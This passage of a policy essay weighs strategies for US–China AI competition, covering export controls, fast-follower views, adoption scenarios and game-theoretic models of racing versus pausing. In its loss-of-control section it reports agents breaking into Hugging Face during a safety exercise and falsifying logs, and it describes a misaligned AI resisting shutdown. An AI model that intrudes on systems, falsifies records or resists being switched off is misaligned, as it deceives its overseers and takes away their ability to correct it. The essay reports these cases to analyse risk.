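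Epoch AI's average lag of seven months is a reasonable starting point for judging how hard it would be to reach a lead of 12 to 24 months. For the lead to reach 12 months by May 2028, two years after the paper appeared, Chinese laboratories would have to make no more than 19 months' worth of American progress over those two years. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only seven months' worth. A 12-month lead therefore requires a moderate Chinese slowdown, while a 24-month lead requires something close to a collapse in Chinese progress.

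In the other future, Washington does not act and China is only a few months behind. Chinese companies and the Chinese state adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and the Chinese military uses it to break into more infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and run cheap, "good enough" models in them. Anthropic thinks American chip sales to China would help them do this, because China could use the American chips at home and export its own older ones.

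In this second future, American models are still slightly better, but the United States loses ground because China puts AI to work faster and sells it more cheaply. A ban on chip sales would only partly solve that problem.

Anthropic asks for policies of three kinds:

- Tighter controls on compute, with more money for enforcement. They would cover smuggled chips, chipmaking equipment and the foreign data centres where Chinese companies can legally rent American chips. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the data-centre loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper appeared.
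- Action against distillation, including a law that makes clear it is illegal when laboratories harvest a rival's outputs through fraudulent accounts, and help for American companies to share information about such attacks.
- Government support for exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American systems before cheap Chinese ones become established.

### Where these arguments fit among the eight worlds

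| | Is superintelligence attainable? | Is catch-up hard? | Is China racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Transformative AI by 2028 | Not yet, but Washington can make it hard | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Yes, with an intelligence explosion around 2027 or 2028 | Partly: the lag is short, but China never closes it | Yes, from 2026 in its scenario |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, perhaps soon after 2027 | Only if American laboratories stop China from stealing their work | Not yet, but it will |

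Anthropic's two futures correspond roughly to Worlds One and Three. In both, powerful AI arrives and China wants to lead. They differ only in how easily China can catch up. The paper does not cover futures in which AI levels off or China is content to follow. Transformative AI is a looser concept than superintelligence. Anthropic, like Sullivan, rejects the idea of a race with a finish line.

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project agree that America should lead but disagree about what would keep it ahead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and that it could build power stations much faster than the United States. He therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their algorithms, which he thought could be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more compute. The AI Futures Project thought the algorithms would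 leak anyway and that the lead would depend on chips. Sullivan's estimate of how few chips China was making in 2026 suggests that Aschenbrenner underestimated how hard it would be for China to make them.

### Could controls help China build its own chips?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has long warned that export controls may speed up China's development of advanced chips and lead it to build supply chains that future controls cannot affect. Like the sceptics in the ICLE brief, he thinks these drawbacks matter more if AI is slow to affect national power.

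Like Sullivan, Anthropic replies that Beijing's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, and adds that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that importing American chips would not slow China's efforts to make its own.

These replies are reasonable but incomplete. Beijing may always have wanted a domestic industry, but a ban also gives Chinese companies that prefer Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. The extra demand will help Huawei much less if it can't get the equipment to make more chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment are therefore essential to this strategy, and the worst policy for Washington would be to ban chip sales to China while still selling it the equipment to make its own.

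The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could enforce its controls properly for a few hundred million dollars. It predicts that weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that almost disappears by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a large lead to 2035 and beyond. If those estimates are roughly right, enforcement is cheap compared with almost anything else a government could do about AI.

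### Would a lead of a year or two be enough to matter?

Ding also thinks Anthropic greatly overestimates how quickly a better model makes a country more powerful. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that adoption was always slow. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He argues that China is particularly slow to adopt new technology, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a two-year lead might end before it gave the United States much advantage, but a China with equally good models would also be less dangerous than Anthropic fears.

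Cybersecurity is the best counterexample, because an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw without reorganising an army. Anthropic reports that access to its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding accepts that this was a wake-up call but doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

He is less persuasive about AI progress itself. He mocks Anthropic for predicting transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and then moving the date to 2028, and says such predictions always put it two years away. Missed dates are a good reason for caution, but METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, mostly because of AI, which is a reason to take the possibility of short timelines more seriously than he does.

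### Would trying to widen the lead make China race harder?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown and also proposed ways to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory because Amodei wanted both to hold China back and to have its cooperation (People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused him of "fearmongering" (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

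Some Chinese researchers reacted even more strongly. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, who wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu said he stayed at DeepSeek partly because he distrusted American companies, and most of the online comments that Zhang found supported him. This is good evidence that talk of American dominance angers the people who build Chinese AI and gives some of them a motive to work harder, but it doesn't show that Beijing has changed its spending or its goals.

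In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei had already answered the charge of inconsistency. He said he still worried about races, particularly one in which the United States and China were equally matched, and that export controls were compatible with that worry. Anthropic would add that China is already determined to lead and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. If China is that determined, provoking it does little harm, but if it isn't, an open campaign to keep it behind could turn World Two into World One.

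Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the contest could also lead to an attack, since each side would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres before the rival pulled too far ahead. The deal he wanted to offer China was partly meant to prevent this. But Beijing would have to believe an offer that the United States made when it had the least need to keep its word.

Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He argues that tighter chip controls would also undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments come to rely on devices built into chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls might still be worth it but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

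### Anthropic's commercial interest

Many Chinese critics say Anthropic is simply trying to hurt its competitors. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) made this charge six days after the paper appeared. A longer article in June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), argues that the company gains by making Chinese models look like copies, by having Washington restrict its rivals and by getting government help with sales abroad. It cites an analysis that found Anthropic's models dozens of times more expensive than DeepSeek's.

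Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause in AI development. Anthropic made the call three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for safety could help it attract investors.

American critics also see a commercial motive in Anthropic's campaign for restrictions. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox 2026), a hostile opinion column, says the campaign helped Anthropic reach a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Nvidia, which loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling (NBC Los Angeles, *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling 'tall tales'*).

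Anthropic has given up some business because of its position. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to refuse service to majority-Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that future American rules on dealings with China could shrink its market further. These sacrifices make pure greed a less convincing explanation, but Anthropic could still gain overall if weaker Chinese competition is worth more to it than the customers it turned away.

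Zhang believes that Amodei is sincere, and that analysts in Beijing miss this because they look for a commercial motive. Anthropic also points to a motive when it suggests that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile in order to influence American policy. Both sides may be right about each other's interests, but those interests don't show whether export controls on chips work.

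Anthropic's commercial interest matters most when outsiders can't easily check its claims. It knows far more than they do about how Chinese laboratories use its models, so its claims about distillation need independent confirmation. Its claim that China is short of compute requires much less trust, because Chan and the AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion and neither sells AI models. Ding worries that informed criticism will become harder to find, since many of the people best qualified to provide it now work for Anthropic or hope to.

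## The view that rivals will follow quickly

Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but some strategists doubt that Washington can get one. They expect China to reproduce each breakthrough within months, so they would put less effort into building the best model first and more into using AI at home, selling it abroad and preparing for attacks that use it.

### More than one contest

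Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once. They compete over the best models, chips and data centres, whose technology other countries use, and building AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one field does not guarantee a lead in another, so Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which neither country wins outright.

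Kahl still thinks the frontier matters. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, he said that Chinese models were probably six months behind, and that a year or two earlier he would have said one or two years. China's best chips were only 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022. But he thought China was much closer or already ahead in almost every other contest, and he worried most about AI in physical machines. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, lists some of these other contests, including the adoption of AI by the economy and by national security organisations.

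A researcher writing for the Harvard Kennedy School explains why good language models may not help much in factories. Spreading AI through industry takes local governments that act on central guidance, investors willing to fund applications, manufacturers willing to try out robots, and a large home market. China has been building all of these, while an American company with the best model could still lack a factory to use it in. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models make it cheap to put AI into Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots.

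### Why first place might not last

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, goes further in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society), arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate any advance. He writes that the American lead in frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the US tightened export controls. He gives no source for the lower figure, which is well below both Kahl's estimate and Epoch AI's average. He also reports that recent Chinese models came within a few per cent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price, and that small Qwen models running on an iPhone perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier.

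Some of his evidence is about companies and is of little use for comparing countries. He points out that the most popular model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Both of those models are American, so China could still have been well behind even though Anthropic's lead was brief.

Graylin is more convincing on how slowly armies adopt AI. He cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude, partly because security certification can take over a year. If Chinese models are six months behind, a Chinese army that takes less than 14 months to put a new model into service would be using better AI than the American forces did. Graylin says that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays but does not say how long they take.

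Graylin describes the competition as a Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch hares alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. He proposes that both countries focus on practical uses for now and pursue superintelligence together later.

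The stag hunt comparison assumes the point in dispute, that neither country can succeed alone. Catching a stag in the game takes two hunters, but nothing so far shows that building superintelligence takes two countries. If the United States can build it alone and keep the benefits, the comparison doesn't apply. Graylin's advice therefore depends on a separate argument that the United States couldn't keep the benefits for long.

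### What does the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern supposes that the United States reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as the smartest people across most mental work, a year or two before China, and asks what the United States would do with that lead. He argues that China would then know that AGI was possible, know more about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry.

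Gwern writes that Washington could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, license its AGI to Beijing to buy it off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. He doubts that a government would carry out the harsher plans and expects it to settle for an easier stopgap. Asking the AGI for a better idea doesn't help if leaders refuse to carry out the only plans that would work. He thinks the heads of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme.

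The question is a good one, but it seems to assume that the leader stops improving once it reaches AGI. If American systems keep improving, China could match today's American systems in a year and still be a year behind. Catching up matters only if there is some level of AI beyond which further improvement adds little. Nuclear weapons have such a level, because a country with enough warheads to deter an attack does not need the best ones. Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, for much the same reason.

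Serious answers to Gwern include Aschenbrenner's bargain with Beijing and the stronger defences that Sullivan and Feldman recommend. Those defences would also help against hackers and terrorists, who Graylin thinks are a more certain threat than Beijing because they fear retaliation less.

### OpenAI's four futures

Adoption matters much more in a set of scenarios from OpenAI. OpenAI's newsletter series *The Prompt* (2025) presents four possible futures, some led by the United States and some by China. Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* looks two years ahead and uses two drivers, compute and AI adoption. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* describes the original diagram, which plots America's relative compute against American adoption and diffusion.

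| | American compute pulls ahead | American compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI spreads widely** | *America's AI Century*: the United States fixes its infrastructure problems and opens a commanding lead in models and adoption | *The US Standard*: China gains compute but its models lag, and American companies win customers through trust, innovation and alliances |
| **Chinese AI spreads more widely** | *China's AI+ World*: China gains customers through low prices, customised models and deployment on a large scale | *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics*: looser export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American slowdown put China ahead in models, chips and adoption |

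In OpenAI's diagram, China comes out ahead in both futures in the bottom row. Whichever country wins on adoption wins overall, regardless of compute. That fits the view that adoption matters most but is not evidence for it, because the result follows from how OpenAI drew the diagram. OpenAI also sells AI services and builds data centres, so it would gain from a government that put compute and adoption first.

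Sullivan and Feldman's three questions are mostly about causes, and OpenAI's diagram has no axis for any of them. A commanding American lead would look the same on the diagram whether it was in ordinary AI or superintelligence, and whether it would last three months or three years.

But OpenAI includes two problems that Sullivan and Feldman leave off their axes. Power shortages, slow permits or a recession could stall American compute, even if China did nothing new. Foreign customers could also turn down American AI. Sullivan and Feldman discuss both, but mainly as matters for American policy, while OpenAI treats them as uncertainties that could decide the outcome.

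The two schemes are more useful together. In World Three, where everyone can copy superintelligence quickly, American companies might still supply most of the world's AI, or cheap Chinese copies might push them out of the market. Sullivan and Feldman give both cases the same label, although a government would need to spend money quite differently in each.

OpenAI proposes watching China's progress on compute, each country's market share abroad and adoption at home. According to NetEase's Chinese summary, *OpenAI 内部报告*, OpenAI's later report *DeepSeek at 1* judged that the United States still led in capability, especially in science and complex reasoning. The report also said China was gaining on price and breadth of deployment but was short of compute. Of the four futures, this assessment is closest to *China's AI+ World*.

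### Why foreign customers might choose the follower

A government that depends on a closed American model also depends on the company that runs it, and on Washington. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that open Chinese models appeal to countries worried about their sovereignty, because local developers can modify them and run them on their own servers. Partly in response, the Trump administration's plan called for the United States to have leading open models of its own.

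Chinese companies also market their AI directly to governments. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* describes offers from the start-up Zhipu AI that some Chinese media call China's answer to OpenAI's own programme for governments. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that countries that adapt and test an open model such as Kimi K3 do free research for its developer and come to rely on Chinese standards.

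Outsiders have trouble measuring how widely each country's models are used. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits to the websites of American and Chinese language models in 135 countries. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers would not be counted, so web traffic probably understates the use of open models, many of which are Chinese.

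### Who pays for a breakthrough that everyone copies?

Suppose a laboratory spends $12 billion developing a model and earns $1 billion a month from it until a rival offers an equivalent and the profits disappear. The laboratory makes $6 billion if copying takes 18 months, but loses $6 billion if it takes six. The rival may have spent only $1 billion on its copy, so it can make money at prices too low to cover the cost of developing the original.

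Every company would then prefer to come second, but if they all wait, nobody makes the breakthrough. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It is also why Sullivan and Feldman warn that many AI companies would fail in World Three.

US companies already face some pressure from cheaper Chinese models. In February 2026, OpenAI charged $14 for a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) from GPT-5.2, according to *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. DeepSeek charged 42 cents for the same amount from V3.2-Exp, about 3% of OpenAI's price. The two models were not equally good, so DeepSeek's price is not what an exact copy of GPT-5.2 would cost. But the price difference gives customers a strong reason to ask whether they need the better model.

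Investors still see value in frontier laboratories, as Anthropic's stock-market valuation shows. They may expect copying to stay difficult. They may also think a laboratory can keep charging high prices if it releases each new model before rivals have copied the last one. In the example above, a six-month lead would be enough if each new model cost less than $6 billion.

A company can also give the model away and charge for something harder to copy. Graylin says that Alibaba released Qwen openly to bring customers to its cloud computing business, while DeepSeek released its own models openly to attract researchers. A laboratory could instead keep its best model private, which would also prevent distillation, and make money by using it, for instance to design drugs. It would give up the income from selling access.

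Governments could fund frontier research instead, as they do for defence research that no company could profit from. That would fit Sullivan and Feldman's advice to race defensively in World Three, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a strategy that moves public money from the frontier to adoption. If neither companies nor governments funded it, frontier progress would slow, and there would be fewer breakthroughs for anyone to copy.

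### What a few months could be worth

Graylin thinks any advantage in software is temporary, but the damage done with it may last longer. Kahl says China has already planted malware in American infrastructure, probably so it can cut off electricity in a war. A country that was ahead in hacking for only three months could break into its rival's networks in that time, and might keep that access for years. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats Mythos's ability to find hidden software flaws as an early sign that the stakes are growing.

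A lead of a few months would also matter more if science sped up. A paper on international security from OpenAI considers a future in which a century's worth of military science happens every decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Except in cyberattacks, most of that progress would be hard to use before the lead ended, because a navy, for example, can't build a new fleet in six months.

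This objection seriously weakens the case for letting China go first. It matters less to the case for better defences, because the same short lead would let the United States find and repair its weak points before a rival could attack them.

### When the better model wins customers

Kahl thinks the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for many practical tasks, such as translating documents, writing routine code or answering customers' questions. A buyer who needs a model only for such tasks will probably choose the cheaper one.

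Quality matters more when AI has to complete a long task by itself. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 82 per cent of such jobs, while one that is right 95 per cent of the time will finish only about 36 per cent. The second model would score nearly as well on a test of single steps, but few companies would trust it with the whole job.

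The contest to build the most capable AI overlaps with the contest for adoption, because as companies give AI longer tasks, some of them will pay a great deal for a small improvement. But the follower will make the same improvement, perhaps six months later, and many customers can wait that long for a much lower price.

### Following requires a leader

A fast follower needs someone else to make the breakthroughs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from Claude. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on such methods, they would also slow down if the US stopped advancing the frontier, and their short lag would be weak evidence of what they could do on their own.

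Graylin doubts that Chinese laboratories depend so much on copying American companies. He notes that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, and that American companies copy too. Cursor, for example, said it had trained its own advanced coding model, but the model turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Graylin also argues that if Chinese laboratories keep publishing their models, they will in effect do development work for American companies.

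That would make following China a reasonable fallback for the United States, but only while Chinese companies keep publishing. Graylin says Alibaba is already debating whether to protect its revenue instead. If a Chinese laboratory reached superintelligence first, both it and the Chinese government would have much stronger reasons for secrecy.

### The disagreement over export controls

People who expect a short lead in models still disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Kahl fears that the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips will help Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines and factories. He therefore sees adoption as a reason to keep the export controls. OpenAI seems to agree partly, since looser controls contribute to its worst scenario for the United States.

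Graylin would limit the controls to genuine military uses and to threats such as biological and nuclear weapons. Like Ding, he thinks broader controls push China to build its own chips, and he adds that China could later sell the chips abroad with its models. But he accepts that controls could gain some time for military preparations if a war broke out.

His main evidence is that the gap in models narrowed while the controls grew tighter, but it might have narrowed faster without them. He also reports that Beijing requires its companies to get approval before they buy H200s, and that none had been sold by the time he wrote. If Beijing is willing to turn down American chips, offering more of them is unlikely to keep China dependent on American technology. In that case, the sales Kahl worries about may also do less harm than he fears, at least until Beijing changes its mind.

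## The view that racing is the greater danger

Anthropic wants to keep China well behind, and Graylin doubts that anyone can. Other scholars think the race itself is more dangerous than coming second, because a country rushing to win could start a war or build a superintelligence that nobody controls. They want Washington and Beijing to hold back together.

### Three ways a race could end badly

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung begin *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with the possibility that the United States loses. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. If American policy pushed a hesitant Beijing into competing and Beijing then won, the United States would have caused the outcome it feared most.

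People who hold this view also think a race would make war more likely. As AI speeds up fighting, leaders will have less time to think, and some may let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Because AI capability is hard to measure, each government could believe it was the stronger one. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its networks.

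Leaders may also fear that a rival's AI will find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. But a government that believed in the threat might fire early in a crisis even if the threat wasn't real. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries could already go to war over it.

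Losing control of AI is a newer danger. Engineers reward a system for behaving well in training, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, so the system may act differently once people start using it. The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving AI the goals its developers intend. A misaligned superintelligence might harm people without hating them, by using up resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could achieve almost none of its goals once it was off.

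Current AI systems already break rules. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. This evidence doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and Rendall and colleagues accept that experts disagree about it. Their argument depends more on the size of the possible loss, which the winner of the race would suffer as well as the loser.

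A race would raise this risk by giving companies less time for safety work and leading them to move people and chips away from it. Governments would keep more results secret, making it harder for researchers to work together on safety. Officials might also accept dangers they would normally refuse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials who could not bear to fall behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

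Aschenbrenner saw the same danger but wanted the United States to race, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that several things would have to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States reached superintelligence, and then accept American terms. Americans would have to stop any would-be dictator at home from using superintelligence. The US government would also have to care enough about safety to slow down once it was ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. A future administration might care more, but it would still have to be willing to give up part of a hard-won lead.

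### Earlier models of the race

Game theorists have studied when rivals would do better by holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first superintelligence. Each team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer. They found that more information about rivals can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions. In the model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy.

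In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before that country develops it. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country gains by cheating even if it is certain that the other will not.

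Which description fits depends on how bad a loss of control would be and how much the winner would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, tries to calculate the point at which one situation becomes the other. The May 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has public support and scientists agree that it is safe.

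### When does a country gain by pausing?

Roussel and colleagues imagine two countries that each choose once whether to race or pause. Their model has five inputs:

- Δ is the capability gap, which here combines computing power, research progress and national wealth. It is zero when the countries are level. It has no unit of time, so a lag of seven months does not translate into any particular value.
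- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0.7 it still gets 0.3 of what the winner gets.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. At C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory.
- s is the level of safety. A country that pauses has s = 1, and a country that races has s = 0.85, so it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

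The leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country's expected payoff, where r is its rival's level of safety, is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets the loser's payoff. If the winner loses control, both countries suffer a loss of C.

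Suppose two equal countries compete with σ = 0.1 and C = 1. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause or both race, but a country that races alone has an 82 per cent chance. At W = 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What the country and its rival do | Payoff at W = 1 | Payoff at W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
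| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |

At W = 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At W = 0.7, a country does slightly better by pausing if its rival pauses, but still does better by racing if its rival races. A fairly small consolation for the loser therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust.

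Roussel and colleagues also work out how large C must be for a country to pause. In the formulas below, L is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed gained by racing.

- It pauses if its rival pauses when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

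For equal countries with σ at 0.1 and W at 1, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. At W = 0.7 they fall to 0.81 and 5.91. Greater uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less. With σ at 0.2 and W still at 1, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

### Four outcomes

The thresholds produce four kinds of outcome. The examples use W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Outcome | What the countries do | Example |
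|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, even if both would prefer a mutual pause | Equal countries, C below 1.59 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't | Equal countries, C between 1.59 and 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal countries, C above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | A gap of 0.3, C below 3.93 |

Subversion arises because a leader with a gap of 0.3 would win 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, so it has little reason to take risks. The follower will probably lose anyway and can cause a catastrophe only by winning, so it has little to lose from a reckless attempt.

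Roussel and colleagues consider near-parity the most dangerous position because cutting corners is most tempting then. In their formulas, though, a small lead makes racing certain over a wider range of C than exact equality does. Equal countries are certain to race only if C is below 1.59. If one is ahead by 0.13, which gives it a 79 per cent chance of winning, they are certain to race at any C up to about 3.1. The follower then has more to gain by cheating than it would if the countries were equal, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause alone. Once the gap passes about 0.29, the leader always pauses.

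This gives some support to Anthropic's hope that a large lead would make restraint easier, at least for the leader. But the model starts with the gap in place, so it leaves out the danger that trying to widen the gap could provoke China.

The results also depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If officials thought racing carried only a 1 per cent risk but brought the same gain in speed, the thresholds for equal countries at W = 1 would rise from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 38 and 171. Anyone who counts human extinction as a possible result might still put C above 171, but officials who doubted the risk would have plenty of reasons to race.

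Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are starting to take the risk more seriously. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because declarations are easy to sign and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues also give no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

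The model's definition of a "pause" is unusually favourable, because a pause removes all risk and one of the countries still wins safely in the end. Neither country would win under a ban that kept everyone from superintelligence for decades, so the model applies better to a temporary pause for safety than to a lasting moratorium. The model also omits the intermediate option of continuing with more safety work, which Roussel and colleagues suspect would sometimes be the best choice.

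### How catch-up speed would change the result

Catch-up speed would affect at least two of the inputs, though it is not an input itself. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, winning is worth less, so W falls. Equal countries with a W below about 0.39 gain nothing by breaking a mutual pause, even if C is zero. This fits the idea that countries have less reason to cheat in World Three.

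Fast copying also keeps the gap between the countries small, which makes a race more likely, but the fall in W can outweigh this. At W = 0.3, a race is not certain at any gap unless C is below about 0.23.

The worst case is a close race in which the loser can never catch up. This could happen if Chinese laboratories easily matched ordinary American advances, but the first side to achieve recursive self-improvement gained a permanent lead. In that case, evidence that China is following closely today would not be reassuring.

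Fast copying would also undermine the assumption that the race ends once somebody wins. The loser could still build its own superintelligence with fewer precautions, so even a safe American victory would not guarantee safety. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that adding more countries would leave less room for restraint.

### How much verification would an agreement need?

The model does not include any way to verify compliance. Roussel and colleagues note that a moratorium could serve both countries' interests and still fail because neither could check that the other was complying.

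Their payoffs can still be used to estimate how much verification might be enough. If two equal countries have W at 0.7, σ at 0.1 and C at 1, each does better by pausing only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. If C is 3, it needs to be only 23 per cent sure. Leaders who are more afraid of losing control can therefore accept more doubt about whether their rival will cheat. A government that demands near-perfect verification before it will discuss a pause may not be very worried about superintelligence.

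Inspectors would probably begin with chips and data centres, which are easier to find than algorithms. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work indefinitely, because better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit on training compute would have to fall to an eighth within three years to block the same system. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects, and governments might refuse such close inspection.

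### Restraint by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint that depends less on trust. They expect a country to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI. The country might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case it could bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Neither country has much reason to bid for dominance if both know that the bid would fail.

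In the Roussel model, a country is tempted to race alone because the extra speed raises its chance of winning. A rival that could cancel the extra speed by wrecking a training run would remove the temptation without a treaty. The rival would have to find the project, do enough damage, and make its threat believable beforehand.

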